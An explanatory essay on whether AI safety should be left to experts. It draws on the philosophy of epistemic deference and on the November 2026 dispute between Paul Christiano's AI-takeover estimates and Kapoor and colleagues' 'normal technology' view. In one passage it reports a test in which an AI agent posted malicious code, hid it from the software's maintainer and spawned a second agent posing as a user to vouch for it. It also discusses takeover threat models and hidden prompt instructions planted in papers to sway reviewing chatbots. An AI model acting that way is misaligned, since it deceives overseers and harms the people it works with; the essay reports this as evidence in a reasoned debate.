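# Should AI Safety Be Left to Experts, and Who Are the Experts?

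## What does it mean to say that AI safety should be left to experts?

AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. People in the field work on accidents, deliberate misuse, and alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. People disagree about how broad the field is. Much of the public argument concerns existential risk from AI, which is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Some people hold that AI safety is a research problem, so specialists should settle it, rather than the general public or the executives of AI companies. But in November 2026, specialists disagreed among themselves and gave at least two answers.

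On Monday 9 November 2026, the researcher Paul Christiano gave the first of that year's three Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. Few researchers in the field have stronger credentials. According to the organiser's page, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (AI Safety Foundation, 2026), he founded the Alignment Research Center and served as technical director of the US AI Safety Institute. Before that, he worked at OpenAI, where he developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. He began the lecture by telling the audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and that a person would have about as much chance of stopping them as of stopping the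 US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he put the chance at "something like a coin flip". A week later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year alone nearer to 10% than to 1%.

Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, took the same side. Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that Hinton thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He compared the task to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult.

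On 10 November, the day of Christiano's second lecture, three other researchers announced a new non-profit organisation and set out its worldview in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but the drugs will still have to pass through clinical trials that take years. They say many AI chief executives ignore such bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics. Their view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. That paper counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies,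 and contrasts this view of AI with treating it as something like a separate species.

The two camps only partly disagree. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to measure it, but they doubt the step from a very capable system to a transformed world. Christiano's scenario doesn't seem to need hospitals or regulators to adopt anything. In Patel's summary, he thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. So the crux is probably the unsettled question of whether a sufficiently capable system has to wait for slow human institutions or can bypass them.

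AI safety is about 25 years old as a field and developed largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised one of the field's best-known thought experiments, about an AI that single-mindedly makes paperclips, in a 2003 paper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley in 2016. Most academics still thought it "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal. People who took it seriously found jobs at companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, or at non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar,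 fund much of the non-profit work. Britain and the United States set up government institutes in 2023. Universities have since become more receptive, and applications to one training programme for new researchers rose about twentyfold in three years. But the field still has no degree or licence that identifies its members, and much of its work appears first on preprint servers or on a web forum, LessWrong.

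### Three claims in one slogan

"Leave AI safety to the experts" can mean at least three things. The factual claim is that the answers to AI safety questions do not depend on a vote. The evidential claim is that specialists' opinions are the best evidence about those answers. The political claim is that specialists should decide what to do. The factual claim sounds like common sense, and someone who accepts it can easily believe they have accepted the political claim as well.

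Even the factual claim needs a little care. Whether a certain way of training a model makes it deceive its users depends on how the model works, and no vote can change that. But Christiano's coin-flip estimate of a takeover by late 2029 assumes that development goes on as rapidly as possible, and he hopes the real figure is lower because he hopes governments will slow development sharply. The real chance therefore depends partly on what governments do, which in a democracy depends partly on votes. Votes can't change how likely a takeover is if developers go as fast as they can.

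Even if the factual claim, in this more careful form, is true, it does not follow that specialists know the answers. Whether the position of the planets at a person's birth shapes that person's character is a question of fact, and astrologers have given it more attention than anyone else, yet their opinions are very poor evidence about it. Unlike astrologers, AI researchers build working systems and run experiments, but a question can have a definite answer that nobody yet has the instruments to find. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) describes an urgent need for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. If that is right, some of what specialists believe about that safety is judgement that has not been checked by measurement. To get from the factual claim to the evidential one, somebody has to show that specialists' training or access makes their opinions reliable,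 and more reliable than any other source an outsider could consult. Specialists may meet that standard on how models behave in tests but not on how governments will respond to those models.

The step from the evidential claim to the political one fails for a different reason. A surgeon may know better than anyone the odds that an operation will succeed, but the patient still decides whether to have it. The surgeon can know the odds without knowing how the patient weighs them, and even guessing the patient's wishes perfectly would not give the surgeon the right to operate.

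When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he wrote that he did not think the industry was "on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level" (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). His knowledge of AI systems helps him judge how large the risk is and whether it is falling. Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on how much danger people should bear, for what benefit, and who may agree to it on their behalf. These questions hardly matter if the chance of takeover is one in ten, since nearly everybody would call that too high, but at one in ten thousand, people who agreed on the number could still disagree about whether to go ahead.

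There is also a practical difficulty with the political claim, which is that the specialists want different things. Christiano thinks that companies should pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Kapoor and colleagues allow that slowing down can buy valuable time, but they object to treating it as the main defence, and want to put society's resilience, its capacity to absorb harm and recover, at the centre. Telling specialists to decide would not tell anyone which of these to do. (Somebody could, it is true, hold the political claim without the evidential one, and want a small technical body in charge because it can act fast and keep secrets, while thinking little of its forecasts. That would be an argument about speed and secrecy, with expertise playing a minor part.)

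People sometimes make the stronger claim that the answers in AI safety depend *only* on expert opinion. Taken literally, this is false. If every specialist changed their mind overnight without any new results, people might behave differently, but the models already running would be as safe or as dangerous as before. Hinton changed his mind more slowly. He told the Toronto audience that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than humans. He now fears the opposite, and he has been a leading specialist while holding each view. At most one of those opinions can be right, and his change of mind did not make it right.

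Answers to research questions depend on evidence. In his lecture, Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub in order to complete a task. When the human who maintained the software got in its way, he said, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request. Kapoor and colleagues have more reassuring evidence. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers flatly rejected the papers that the agents wrote. Other researchers can repeat such tests or argue about what the results imply. Neither finding settles the larger dispute, because one episode of deceit is far from a takeover and a verdict on one generation of models may not hold for the next. The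 tests by Kapoor and colleagues also relied on expert opinion, but the experts were judging papers that the agents had produced.

Most people cannot repeat the tests or judge whether someone else has interpreted them correctly. They can instead practice what philosophers call epistemic deference, which means believing something because a person or group they judge better placed to know believes it. This deference applies only to beliefs, so a patient can fully accept a surgeon's estimate of the odds and still decline the operation.

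### Being an expert and being thought one

The evidential claim also leaves open who the experts are. The most useful definition here is from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which defines an objective expert in a domain as someone with more true beliefs, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Goldman adds that an expert must hold a substantial body of truths, because where nearly everyone is badly wrong, a person could do better than most by avoiding a few popular mistakes. An expert must also have the skill to use that knowledge to reach true answers to new questions. This last condition matters a lot in AI safety, because the systems that people worry about most do not exist yet and every question about them is new.

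A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, correctly or not. The evidential claim is plausible only for objective experts, but an outsider sees only reputations. Hinton's reputation includes a Nobel Prize and more than 800,000 citations, which are excellent evidence that he knows a great deal about neural networks but weaker evidence that he can tell how soon one might escape control.

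Goldman also distinguishes between a field's primary and secondary questions, a distinction that fits the November dispute fairly well. The primary questions are the ones researchers chiefly want to answer, such as whether a takeover is likely. The secondary questions concern the state of the evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. In a weak sense, anyone who knows the secondary questions thoroughly is an expert, and Christiano and Kapoor both seem to qualify. In the strong sense, an expert must also be largely right about the primary questions. If two people flatly contradict each other on those, at least one of them is not an expert in the strong sense.

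In Goldman's account, expertise always belongs to a domain, and "AI safety" covers several. How a model behaves under a given kind of training is a question for machine-learning researchers. Kapoor and colleagues' argument depends on how fast hospitals and courts can absorb a new technology, and a historian or an economist might know more about that. Someone who proposes to leave AI safety to experts therefore has to specify which experts they mean for each question.

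### Who else might decide

The main rivals to the specialists are executives, politicians and the public. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue (2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides.

The case for counting executives as experts is that they see their companies' models before anyone outside does and can act on what they see. Millar (2026) recounts in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call. Millar finds Amodei's and Altman's statements full of contradictions, given that their companies had just disclosed safety failures of their own. But executives can have the power to slow a project down, which most researchers lack.

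Politicians can pass laws that bind every company at once, and voters can remove them from office. But they usually have less expertise, and they may be asking a different question. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes a speech that same month in which President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. His claim is about who gets superintelligence first and doesn't address whether the winner could control it. Sinha thinks the researchers' talk of rogue synthetic minds misleads people as badly as the hype does.

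People who argue for giving the public a say point out that its members would bear the harm and have not been asked whether they accept the risk. This argument doesn't depend on the public understanding neural networks, so it challenges the political claim but not the evidential claim. The case for executives is more of a challenge to the evidential claim, because their supporters say they know things that outside researchers do not.

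Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism, the movement that funds many AI safety specialists, has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI. He argues that humanists should take the lead. The same people often move between specialist, government and company roles. Christiano, for example, has worked for OpenAI, the US government and a nonprofit, and he now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Patel notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen in their interview.

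## Why believe experts instead of judging for oneself?

Nobody can check more than a small part of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) listed some of his beliefs for which he had no evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but not for all of them. He might never understand some of it, such as the mathematical evidence for relativity, because he had struggled badly with first-year calculus.

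If a belief without evidence is irrational, most of an educated person's beliefs are irrational. The philosopher Hardwig avoids this conclusion by arguing that a person may also have good reason to believe something if she has good reason to think that *somebody else* has the evidence. For example, a patient may believe that laetrile doesn't cure cancer because a cancer researcher told her so. Her reason is that the researcher has done the necessary work, which isn't further evidence against laetrile. So a chain of trust is sound only if it ends with someone who has looked at the evidence.

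Hardwig says that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A patient who reads up on her symptoms and then overrules her doctor replaces a trained judgement with a cruder one. She can raise objections, but the doctor is better able to judge them, and she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her.

Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which measured the production of short-lived "charmed" particles. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The team then went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. One person doing the whole experiment alone would have finished long after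 it was obsolete.

Hardwig's argument that experts are less likely to be mistaken applies only where long inquiry is both necessary and *effective* for finding the answer. Particle physics meets that condition. The question of whether AI will escape human control needs long inquiry, but nobody has yet shown that such inquiry is effective. Hardwig also grants that when even the best experts disagree, a layperson should suspend belief or, if that is impossible, settle the matter on some admittedly non-rational basis. His argument therefore doesn't justify reading a few essays by Christiano and by Kapoor and colleagues and then deciding who is right.

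Goldman objects that Hardwig makes trust sound blind, when a listener can often learn something about the speaker. If you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby describes the passing traffic, you have some reason to believe the descriptions. You lose that reason if you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

### Two ways to defer

Someone who fully trusts an expert still has to decide what to do with their own opinion. On the pre-emption view, they should set it aside. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, explains that an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" rather than adding to them. The person still has the old reasons but no longer counts them towards the answer. For example, a driver who accepts the authority of traffic law stops at a red light without weighing her hurry against the price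 of a ticket.

Zagzebski thinks believing an authority is justified when a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out herself. It is also justified when the resulting belief is more likely to survive the person's own later reflection. Zagzebski sees no conflict with intellectual independence, because the person's own judgement leads her to the authority.

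Zagzebski's main argument comes from the political philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose you are wrong more often than some authority, and you make up your own mind before leaning towards its answer. You make mistakes at its rate when you end up agreeing with it and at your own higher rate when you still overrule it, so you match its record only if you follow it every time. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and subjects predict the next colour. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. Humans tend to guess green on about three-quarters of the trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

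In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey thinks we should never behave like the rats. On her advisor view, a person should add an expert's opinion to their other evidence, much as a juror weighs expert testimony at a trial. The opinion can be strong enough evidence to outweigh the rest nearly every time. She points out that a human who gave enough weight to green being the better bet would also choose it every time, without replacing any reasons. She also thinks a person can sometimes be right more often than the authority, by following it except when they know it is wrong.

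One objection to the advisor view is that a complete novice has nothing to add. Someone listening to a forensic scientist talk about gunshot residue, for example, may have no idea how to assess the claims. Lackey replies that the novice can still have evidence about the scientist's reliability, and that weighing this evidence may lead to near-total deference. In such cases the two views have almost the same practical result, but their results differ when the layperson knows a little about the subject.

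### A worked example

Suppose an expert answers yes/no questions correctly 80% of the time, and you answer them correctly 60% of the time. Before either of you answers, "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. You and the expert also make errors independently, so knowing that the expert got a question wrong doesn't help predict whether you did.

Out of 100 questions, you and the expert will both be right on 48 (0.8 × 0.6 × 100) and both wrong on 8 (0.2 × 0.4 × 100). You therefore agree on 56 questions, and the expert is right on 48 of them. You disagree on the other 44, and the expert is right on 32 of those.

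| | Questions | Expert right | Confidence in the expert's answer, adding your view | Confidence under pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You agree | 56 | 48 | 85.7% | 80% |
| You disagree | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 80% |
| All questions | 100 | 80 | 80% on average | 80% |

The pre-emption figure is correct on average, but it leaves out whether you agreed with the expert, which you know. The two methods still always lead you to the same answer, because the expert is more likely to be right even when you disagree. If you sided with yourself in a random half of the disagreements, your score would fall from 80 to 70, which is Raz's point. The expert's answer would become the less likely one only if at least four people with your record all independently disagreed with it.

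Your own view therefore affects how sure you should be, which matters when a decision requires a certain level of confidence. For example, an official might approve an AI system only if she is at least 75% sure it is safe. If she replaces her own reasons with the expert's judgment, she approves the system whenever the expert calls it safe, but if she adds that judgment to her own reasons, she approves it only when she also thinks it is safe.

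Lackey's exception can also be put into numbers. Suppose you have some special reason for confidence in four of the 44 disagreements, and you are right in three of those. If you overrule the expert on only these four, your score rises to 82. But it is hard to know which four to choose, and people who merely feel certain may choose badly and end up below 80.

The example also assumes that you know your own accuracy. If you are no more accurate than a coin flip, the expert's answer is 80% likely to be right whether or not you agree. If you are right only 40% of the time, perhaps because popular stories have misled you, the figures swap, so the expert's answer is 72.7% likely to be right when you agree and 85.7% likely when you disagree. Few laypeople have a track record on AI safety questions that would show which of these cases describes them.

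Independence is an even bigger assumption. Grundmann, who defends pre-emption in *Preemptive Authority*, notes that an expert has typically already considered all the relevant evidence that a layperson has. If your view rests on part of the expert's evidence, your agreement adds less than the table suggests, though a second reading of the same evidence might still catch a mistake. If you got your view from the expert, your agreement adds nothing. Pre-emption looks most reasonable as a rule of thumb for people who know that their opinion is mostly second-hand. It is harder to defend as a general principle. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, argue formally that it is false given reasonable assumptions about reliability.

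### Objections to deference

An authority can be corrupt or wrong. Hardwig accepts that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. He thinks these accusations matter more when they come from laypeople than from other experts. A biased physicist's colleagues can test her arguments and discover her bias, but a layperson can only accept or reject what she tells them.

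Absurd advice is harder to deal with. Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. She says the patient trusts his belief that this is too many pills more than his judgement that the doctor is an authority, so the doctor loses that status. Lackey doesn't think this is enough. Someone who grew up in a cult may find nothing absurd in what its leader teaches, and on Zagzebski's account that person can rationally believe it. Lackey also asks how the doctor's advice could strike the patient as absurd if he has set aside everything else he knows about pills. Comparing the advice with what he already knows seems a lot like weighing one against the other.

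Grundmann's answer is that an expert's word should replace only the layperson's reasons that belong to the expert's special domain, not general knowledge that doesn't depend on it. The layperson can then reject some outrageous claims but not all of them, which Grundmann thinks is right because some outrageous claims are true. For example, if a rope fits tightly around the equator and someone adds 12 metres to it, it will stand 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round. Most people guess almost nothing, but adding 12 metres to the circumference of a circle of any size adds 12 divided by 2π metres to its radius.

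In his November 2026 lecture, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible. A listener may well find that estimate outrageous, but by Grundmann's standard, this reaction is not in itself a reason to reject it. The listener can still draw on knowledge from outside AI research, such as how governments respond to emergencies, where Christiano has no special authority. This seems to be the most defensible version of pre-emption, although it requires laypeople to work out where an expert's domain ends.

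Deference can also leave people without understanding. In one of Lackey's cases, a cancer specialist called Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The diagnosis is correct, and she knows it, but only because a competent colleague told her, without giving any details. She can't answer any questions about it. Lackey thinks it is wrong for an expert to speak in this position, because experts ought to be able to explain and defend what they assert. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) criticises pre-emption as a "Hobbesian" approach to authority and offers a "Socratic" alternative, in which an expert helps people see where their own considerations fit among the reasons for and against a claim.

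A defender of deference can reply that people can accept an answer and still study it. Grundmann describes a logic student who is sure that an argument is invalid until his instructor, in a hurry, tells him it is valid. The student should believe the instructor, and he can still go home and work out why. This is a fair reply for people who have time to study the answer. But a politician who defers on whether one AI model is safe, and never learns why, will have very little basis for judging the next model.

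Some critics doubt that expert opinion is worth much. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* collects studies in which experts show the same biases as novices. Doctors, like their patients, choose treatments differently depending on whether the outcome is described as a gain or a loss. The order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affects their verdicts. Experienced programmers tend to test software with data that fits what they already believe about it. In one study, an arbitrary starting figure influenced the sentences criminal law experts chose, yet the experts were very confident in their choices. Mizrahi also cites studies in which experts forecast or diagnosed no better than novices. He argues that nobody would trust a watch that was right 55% of the time, so we have no reason to trust an expert who does no better.

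The evidence of bias is good, but it doesn't establish that experts and novices are equally reliable. Two people can share a bias that raises both their estimates by ten points, even if one of them starts much nearer the truth. Mizrahi's own survey of the literature includes cases where novices showed a bias more strongly than experts did. A source that is right 55% of the time on even-odds questions also provides some evidence, though very little. His studies of poor performance threaten the case for deferring to experts more than his studies of bias do, because that case fails where experts really do no better than novices. But a novice who learns that experts do no better has also learned that her own judgement is equally poor, so she should be unsure rather than trust herself instead.

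### Lewis and Yudkowsky

People who write about AI risk have also debated whether to believe experts or judge for themselves, and the debate is partly about their own group. In the 2000s and early 2010s, those who worried about AI were a small group who disagreed with most academics, which raises the question of whether they were right to trust their own judgement.

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of anyone else who is equally well placed to judge. Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their reasons. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knew nothing about trees would settle on 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too, because neither has any reason to think that the other is the one making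 the mistake. If Adam shifted the average towards his own figure because the shape of the leaves still convinces him, he would be counting the leaves twice, since he already took them into account in reaching 80%.

Splitting the difference works here because the two have the same evidence. A footnote in the essay describes a case where it fails. Two people want to know whether two hidden coins both landed heads, and each has learned how a different coin landed. Each says the chance is 50%. Each can then infer that the other's coin landed heads, since anyone who had learned that a coin landed tails would have said 0%. They should both move to 100%, even though the average of their estimates is 50%.

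In practice, Lewis suggests finding the group most likely to be expert on a question, believing them if they agree, and having little confidence in any answer if they don't. He asks people who think the experts are biased, "How are you better?" An amateur economist may be just as ideological as a professional, and knows less economics.

Yudkowsky disagrees. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he argues that how far to trust an institution should depend on its incentives. He defers completely to the stock market on the short-term prices of large companies, because anyone who spots an error there can make a fortune by correcting it. But the governors of the Bank of Japan earned no bonus when the economy grew, and nobody else could profit by correcting their mistakes. So he was willing to believe bloggers who said that the bank was creating too little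 money. When the bank changed course, he reports, the economy grew by 2.3% after a period of decline.

A commenter on the chapter doubted that expertise had failed so clearly. Between 1992 and 2007, Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year, compared with 2.0% in the United States, and its unemployment never rose above 5.6%. The example also fits Lewis's view better than it first appears, because Yudkowsky chose which economists to believe rather than working out Japanese monetary policy for himself. He chose them partly because he had seen their earlier predictions come true, and he later found that Nobel laureates had made similar criticisms. He also admits his own mistakes. The friend who challenged him over Japan had already seen him back a mistaken theory of obesity, and more recently won money from him by betting that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky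 expected.

Yudkowsky and Lewis disagree more about whether people can tell in advance when experts are failing than about markets or textbooks. Yudkowsky thinks people can tell by studying incentives. Lewis finds that people with a reputation for being right against the consensus do better than chance but are still wrong more often than not. But he admits that his own method can go badly wrong when it isn't clear who the experts are. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have denied that a bomb could be many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project knew it could. An outsider needed to know something about the subject to choose between the two groups.

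Yudkowsky's best example may be AI alignment. Before 2015 hardly any academics worked on it, and he asks whether he should have concluded that nothing useful could be done. Later events suggest not, since universities and governments have taken the subject up. But this supports only fairly limited confidence, because deciding that a neglected question deserves study takes much less certainty than overruling people who have studied it. In his chapter, Yudkowsky also describes spending about $600 on 130 light bulbs when standard light boxes failed to relieve his wife's seasonal depression. He did this without first persuading himself that he knew more than doctors did, and her symptoms mostly went away. In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson describes the book's question as when a person may "act as if" they know better than leading experts. If the test is cheap,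 a person can reasonably act that way while still thinking that the experts are probably right.

### Keeping two opinions

If everybody deferred, nobody would find the experts' mistakes. Lewis accepts this objection, and a commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* offers a model of it based on unpublished simulations. People guess a cow's weight one after another, each blending their own estimate with the average of the guesses so far. The more they defer to the average, the more slowly it approaches the true weight. With no deference, the first guess makes up 1% of the average after 100 guesses. That share rises to about 11% if everyone bases half of their guess on the average so far, and to about 66% if they base 90% of it on that average.

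Each of them may still have behaved sensibly. A late guesser who wants to be as accurate as possible has good reason to give weight to the average. Announcing the blended figure does the harm, because later guessers treat it as new information.

Lewis's solution is for people to keep two opinions. One is their own impression, or what they would believe "by my lights". The other is their view "all things considered", after taking account of what everyone else thinks. Suppose Adam, Beatrice and a newcomer called Charlie privately put the chance that a tree is an oak at 80%, 40% and 40%. The average is 53%. If Beatrice instead reports 60%, having moved halfway to Adam's figure out of respect for him, the average becomes 60% because Adam's opinion has counted one and a half times. Lewis therefore thinks people should usually publish their own impression and keep the other view for themselves.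 A researcher can then spend years on an unpopular theory while admitting that it is probably wrong, because the field benefits from having someone check.

*Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief* (Everett, 2015) similarly distinguishes two senses of rational belief. In one, a person believes whatever is most probable given all the evidence, including what other people say. In the other, they believe what the objective evidence and arguments support, even if this makes them less likely to be right.

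The distinction is useful for AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post from October 2022, warned that many people who quoted a date had never formed their own view. Their numbers might look like the agreement of a whole community but all come from the same ten or so people. The post asked people to say where their figure came from. For example, they might explain that they had spent half an hour putting their own numbers into another researcher's model, that they trusted one named forecaster, or that they had no view and didn't know whom to trust.

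Keeping the two opinions apart is hard. One commenter on the post said that they "bleed into each other over time". Technical arguments can also hide deference. Someone who hears a technical reason why powerful AI is ten years away may think the reason persuaded them, when really they were impressed by whoever gave it. They may also never have heard the counterarguments. The author replied that accepting an argument because it is convincing doesn't count as deference. That is right in principle, but people can't always tell whether they were convinced or were deferring.

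The opinion an expert should give also depends on who is asking. Someone combining the views of twenty researchers needs their separate impressions. A minister who can consult only one adviser needs that adviser's all-things-considered view, which takes into account how many colleagues disagree. If the adviser gives only a personal impression, the minister misses evidence that they have no other way to get.

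## How can an outsider tell who is an expert?

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman takes up a harder version, the novice/two-expert problem, in which two apparent experts contradict each other and a novice who knows too little to judge their claims directly has to decide which to trust more. Anyone who hears Christiano's Toronto lecture and then reads Kapoor and colleagues is likely to face this problem.

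Experts can judge each other more easily than outsiders can. A physicist can compare a colleague's statements with what she already believes about physics. If they match, she can ask that colleague about people whose work she doesn't know. A novice has no opinions she can use this way. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror didn't see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

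Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that an outsider might use to judge between rival experts: the arguments the rivals give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these. In AI safety, three of the five raise large questions: whether the experts' predictions have come true, how much agreement counts when experts influence one another, and how far commercial interests affect what company staff say. But an outsider usually sees the arguments and credentials first.

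### Judging by the arguments

Goldman calls a statement in the experts' subject esoteric for a novice if she can't find out for herself whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. A statement can be esoteric even when she understands every word, as with the claim that AI systems could take control within three years. An esoteric statement can become exoteric later. Most people today can't say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see.

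Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, meaning that an outsider can't check them, and she is also badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. In the November dispute, Kapoor and colleagues seem to rely on more premises an outsider can check than Christiano does. Anyone can confirm their point about slow clinical trials, whereas Christiano's case depends more on how a very capable system would behave inside a data centre. An outsider may find Kapoor and colleagues more convincing for that reason alone, even though the dispute depends mainly on premises she can't check.

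Goldman thinks an outsider can still learn something from how a debate between two experts goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, and so is more likely to be right. He treats this as inconclusive evidence. Quick and smooth answers are even weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

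Grundmann doubts that performance in debate is any substantial evidence of expertise. A quack can raise objections and answer questions as fast as a real expert can. Counting only good objections and correct answers would solve this, but a novice would have to be an expert to identify them.

Grundmann illustrates the point with a German television debate from January 2019. Cities were considering bans on diesel cars because of a legal limit on nitrogen oxides, and the guests disagreed about whether small breaches of the limit did any harm. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, had argued that if they did, regular smokers, who breathe in far higher concentrations, would die within months. He was quick-witted and had common sense on his side, while the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann argued awkwardly, citing numbers and countless studies. Both men were professors, and press reports the next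 day described a baffled audience and gave Köhler a slight edge. But Wichmann was actively researching the toxic effects of nitrogen oxides, and the great majority of specialists agreed with him, whereas Köhler was a hospital director who had never researched them. Grundmann says viewers could have learned this from Wikipedia.

Arguments are more useful for ruling people out than for identifying experts. A novice can often check whether someone has quoted an opponent fairly or left out half of a study's findings. Grundmann counts such misrepresentation as a reason to stop trusting someone. Its absence doesn't show expertise, since plenty of honest people know nothing about the subject.

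### Credentials in a field without a licence

When a university awards a degree, other experts vouch that the graduate has mastered what they consider the field's basic methods and accepts what they consider its basic facts. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the judgment of the people who issue it. Someone with a diploma in phrenology, the old practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, could have known the subject thoroughly and still been unable to tell anyone's character that way.

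AI safety has no degree or licence to look for, so an outsider has to rely on other signs. Transformer, whose main funder also pays for much of the field's research, describes several of them. A preprint is weak evidence of expertise because no reviewer has to approve it. Membership of the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, is somewhat stronger evidence. To join, a writer has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of excellent alignment work on LessWrong. The forum's moderators say that a job in alignment isn't enough.

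Fellowships are closer to a conventional credential. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors and is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. A place there shows that experienced people saw promise in the applicant. A job at a leading AI company shows that the company thought someone worth hiring, and it may give them access to models that outsiders can't study, though company staff can't always publish what they find.

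Knowing someone personally also matters. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet". This is a sensible way to save time and may well pick good people, but it helps an outsider only if she already trusts Altair.

The people whose esteem makes someone's reputation also disagree with each other. David Krueger, the AI professor in Montreal, has written that some claims on LessWrong make established academics think its users are very confident and know very little. Researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of how computers handle text, complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of models tend to "rediscover" existing methods. A writer can therefore be highly regarded on the forum but not in a university department,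 and an outsider needs some reason to prefer one group's judgment.

### What peer review adds

Peer review could help outsiders identify experts, because the reviewers are meant to be independent of the authors. A reviewer from another part of computer science may recognise a "new" method as an old one. But even in a healthy field, accepting a paper doesn't certify that it is true. Grundmann notes that reviewers accept papers they find important and well argued, though they may disagree with the conclusions.

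Peer review is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in any other field. For a researcher who expects human-level AI within two years, three months is an eighth of the time left. The quality of reviewing in computer science has also declined. The work is hard, unpaid and compulsory, and some reviewers have had ChatGPT do it for them. ICML, a major conference, condemned this practice and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a chatbot.

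Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. Some said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. That is a good reason if papers are only meant to inform colleagues, but it is discouraging for an outsider, who could have learned something from a stranger's approval that she can't learn from a colleague's.

### Cognitive islands

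In some fields, only experts can recognise other experts. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls these fields cognitive islands and says they have neither a test of expertise whose result a novice can interpret nor a link to another field that has such a test.

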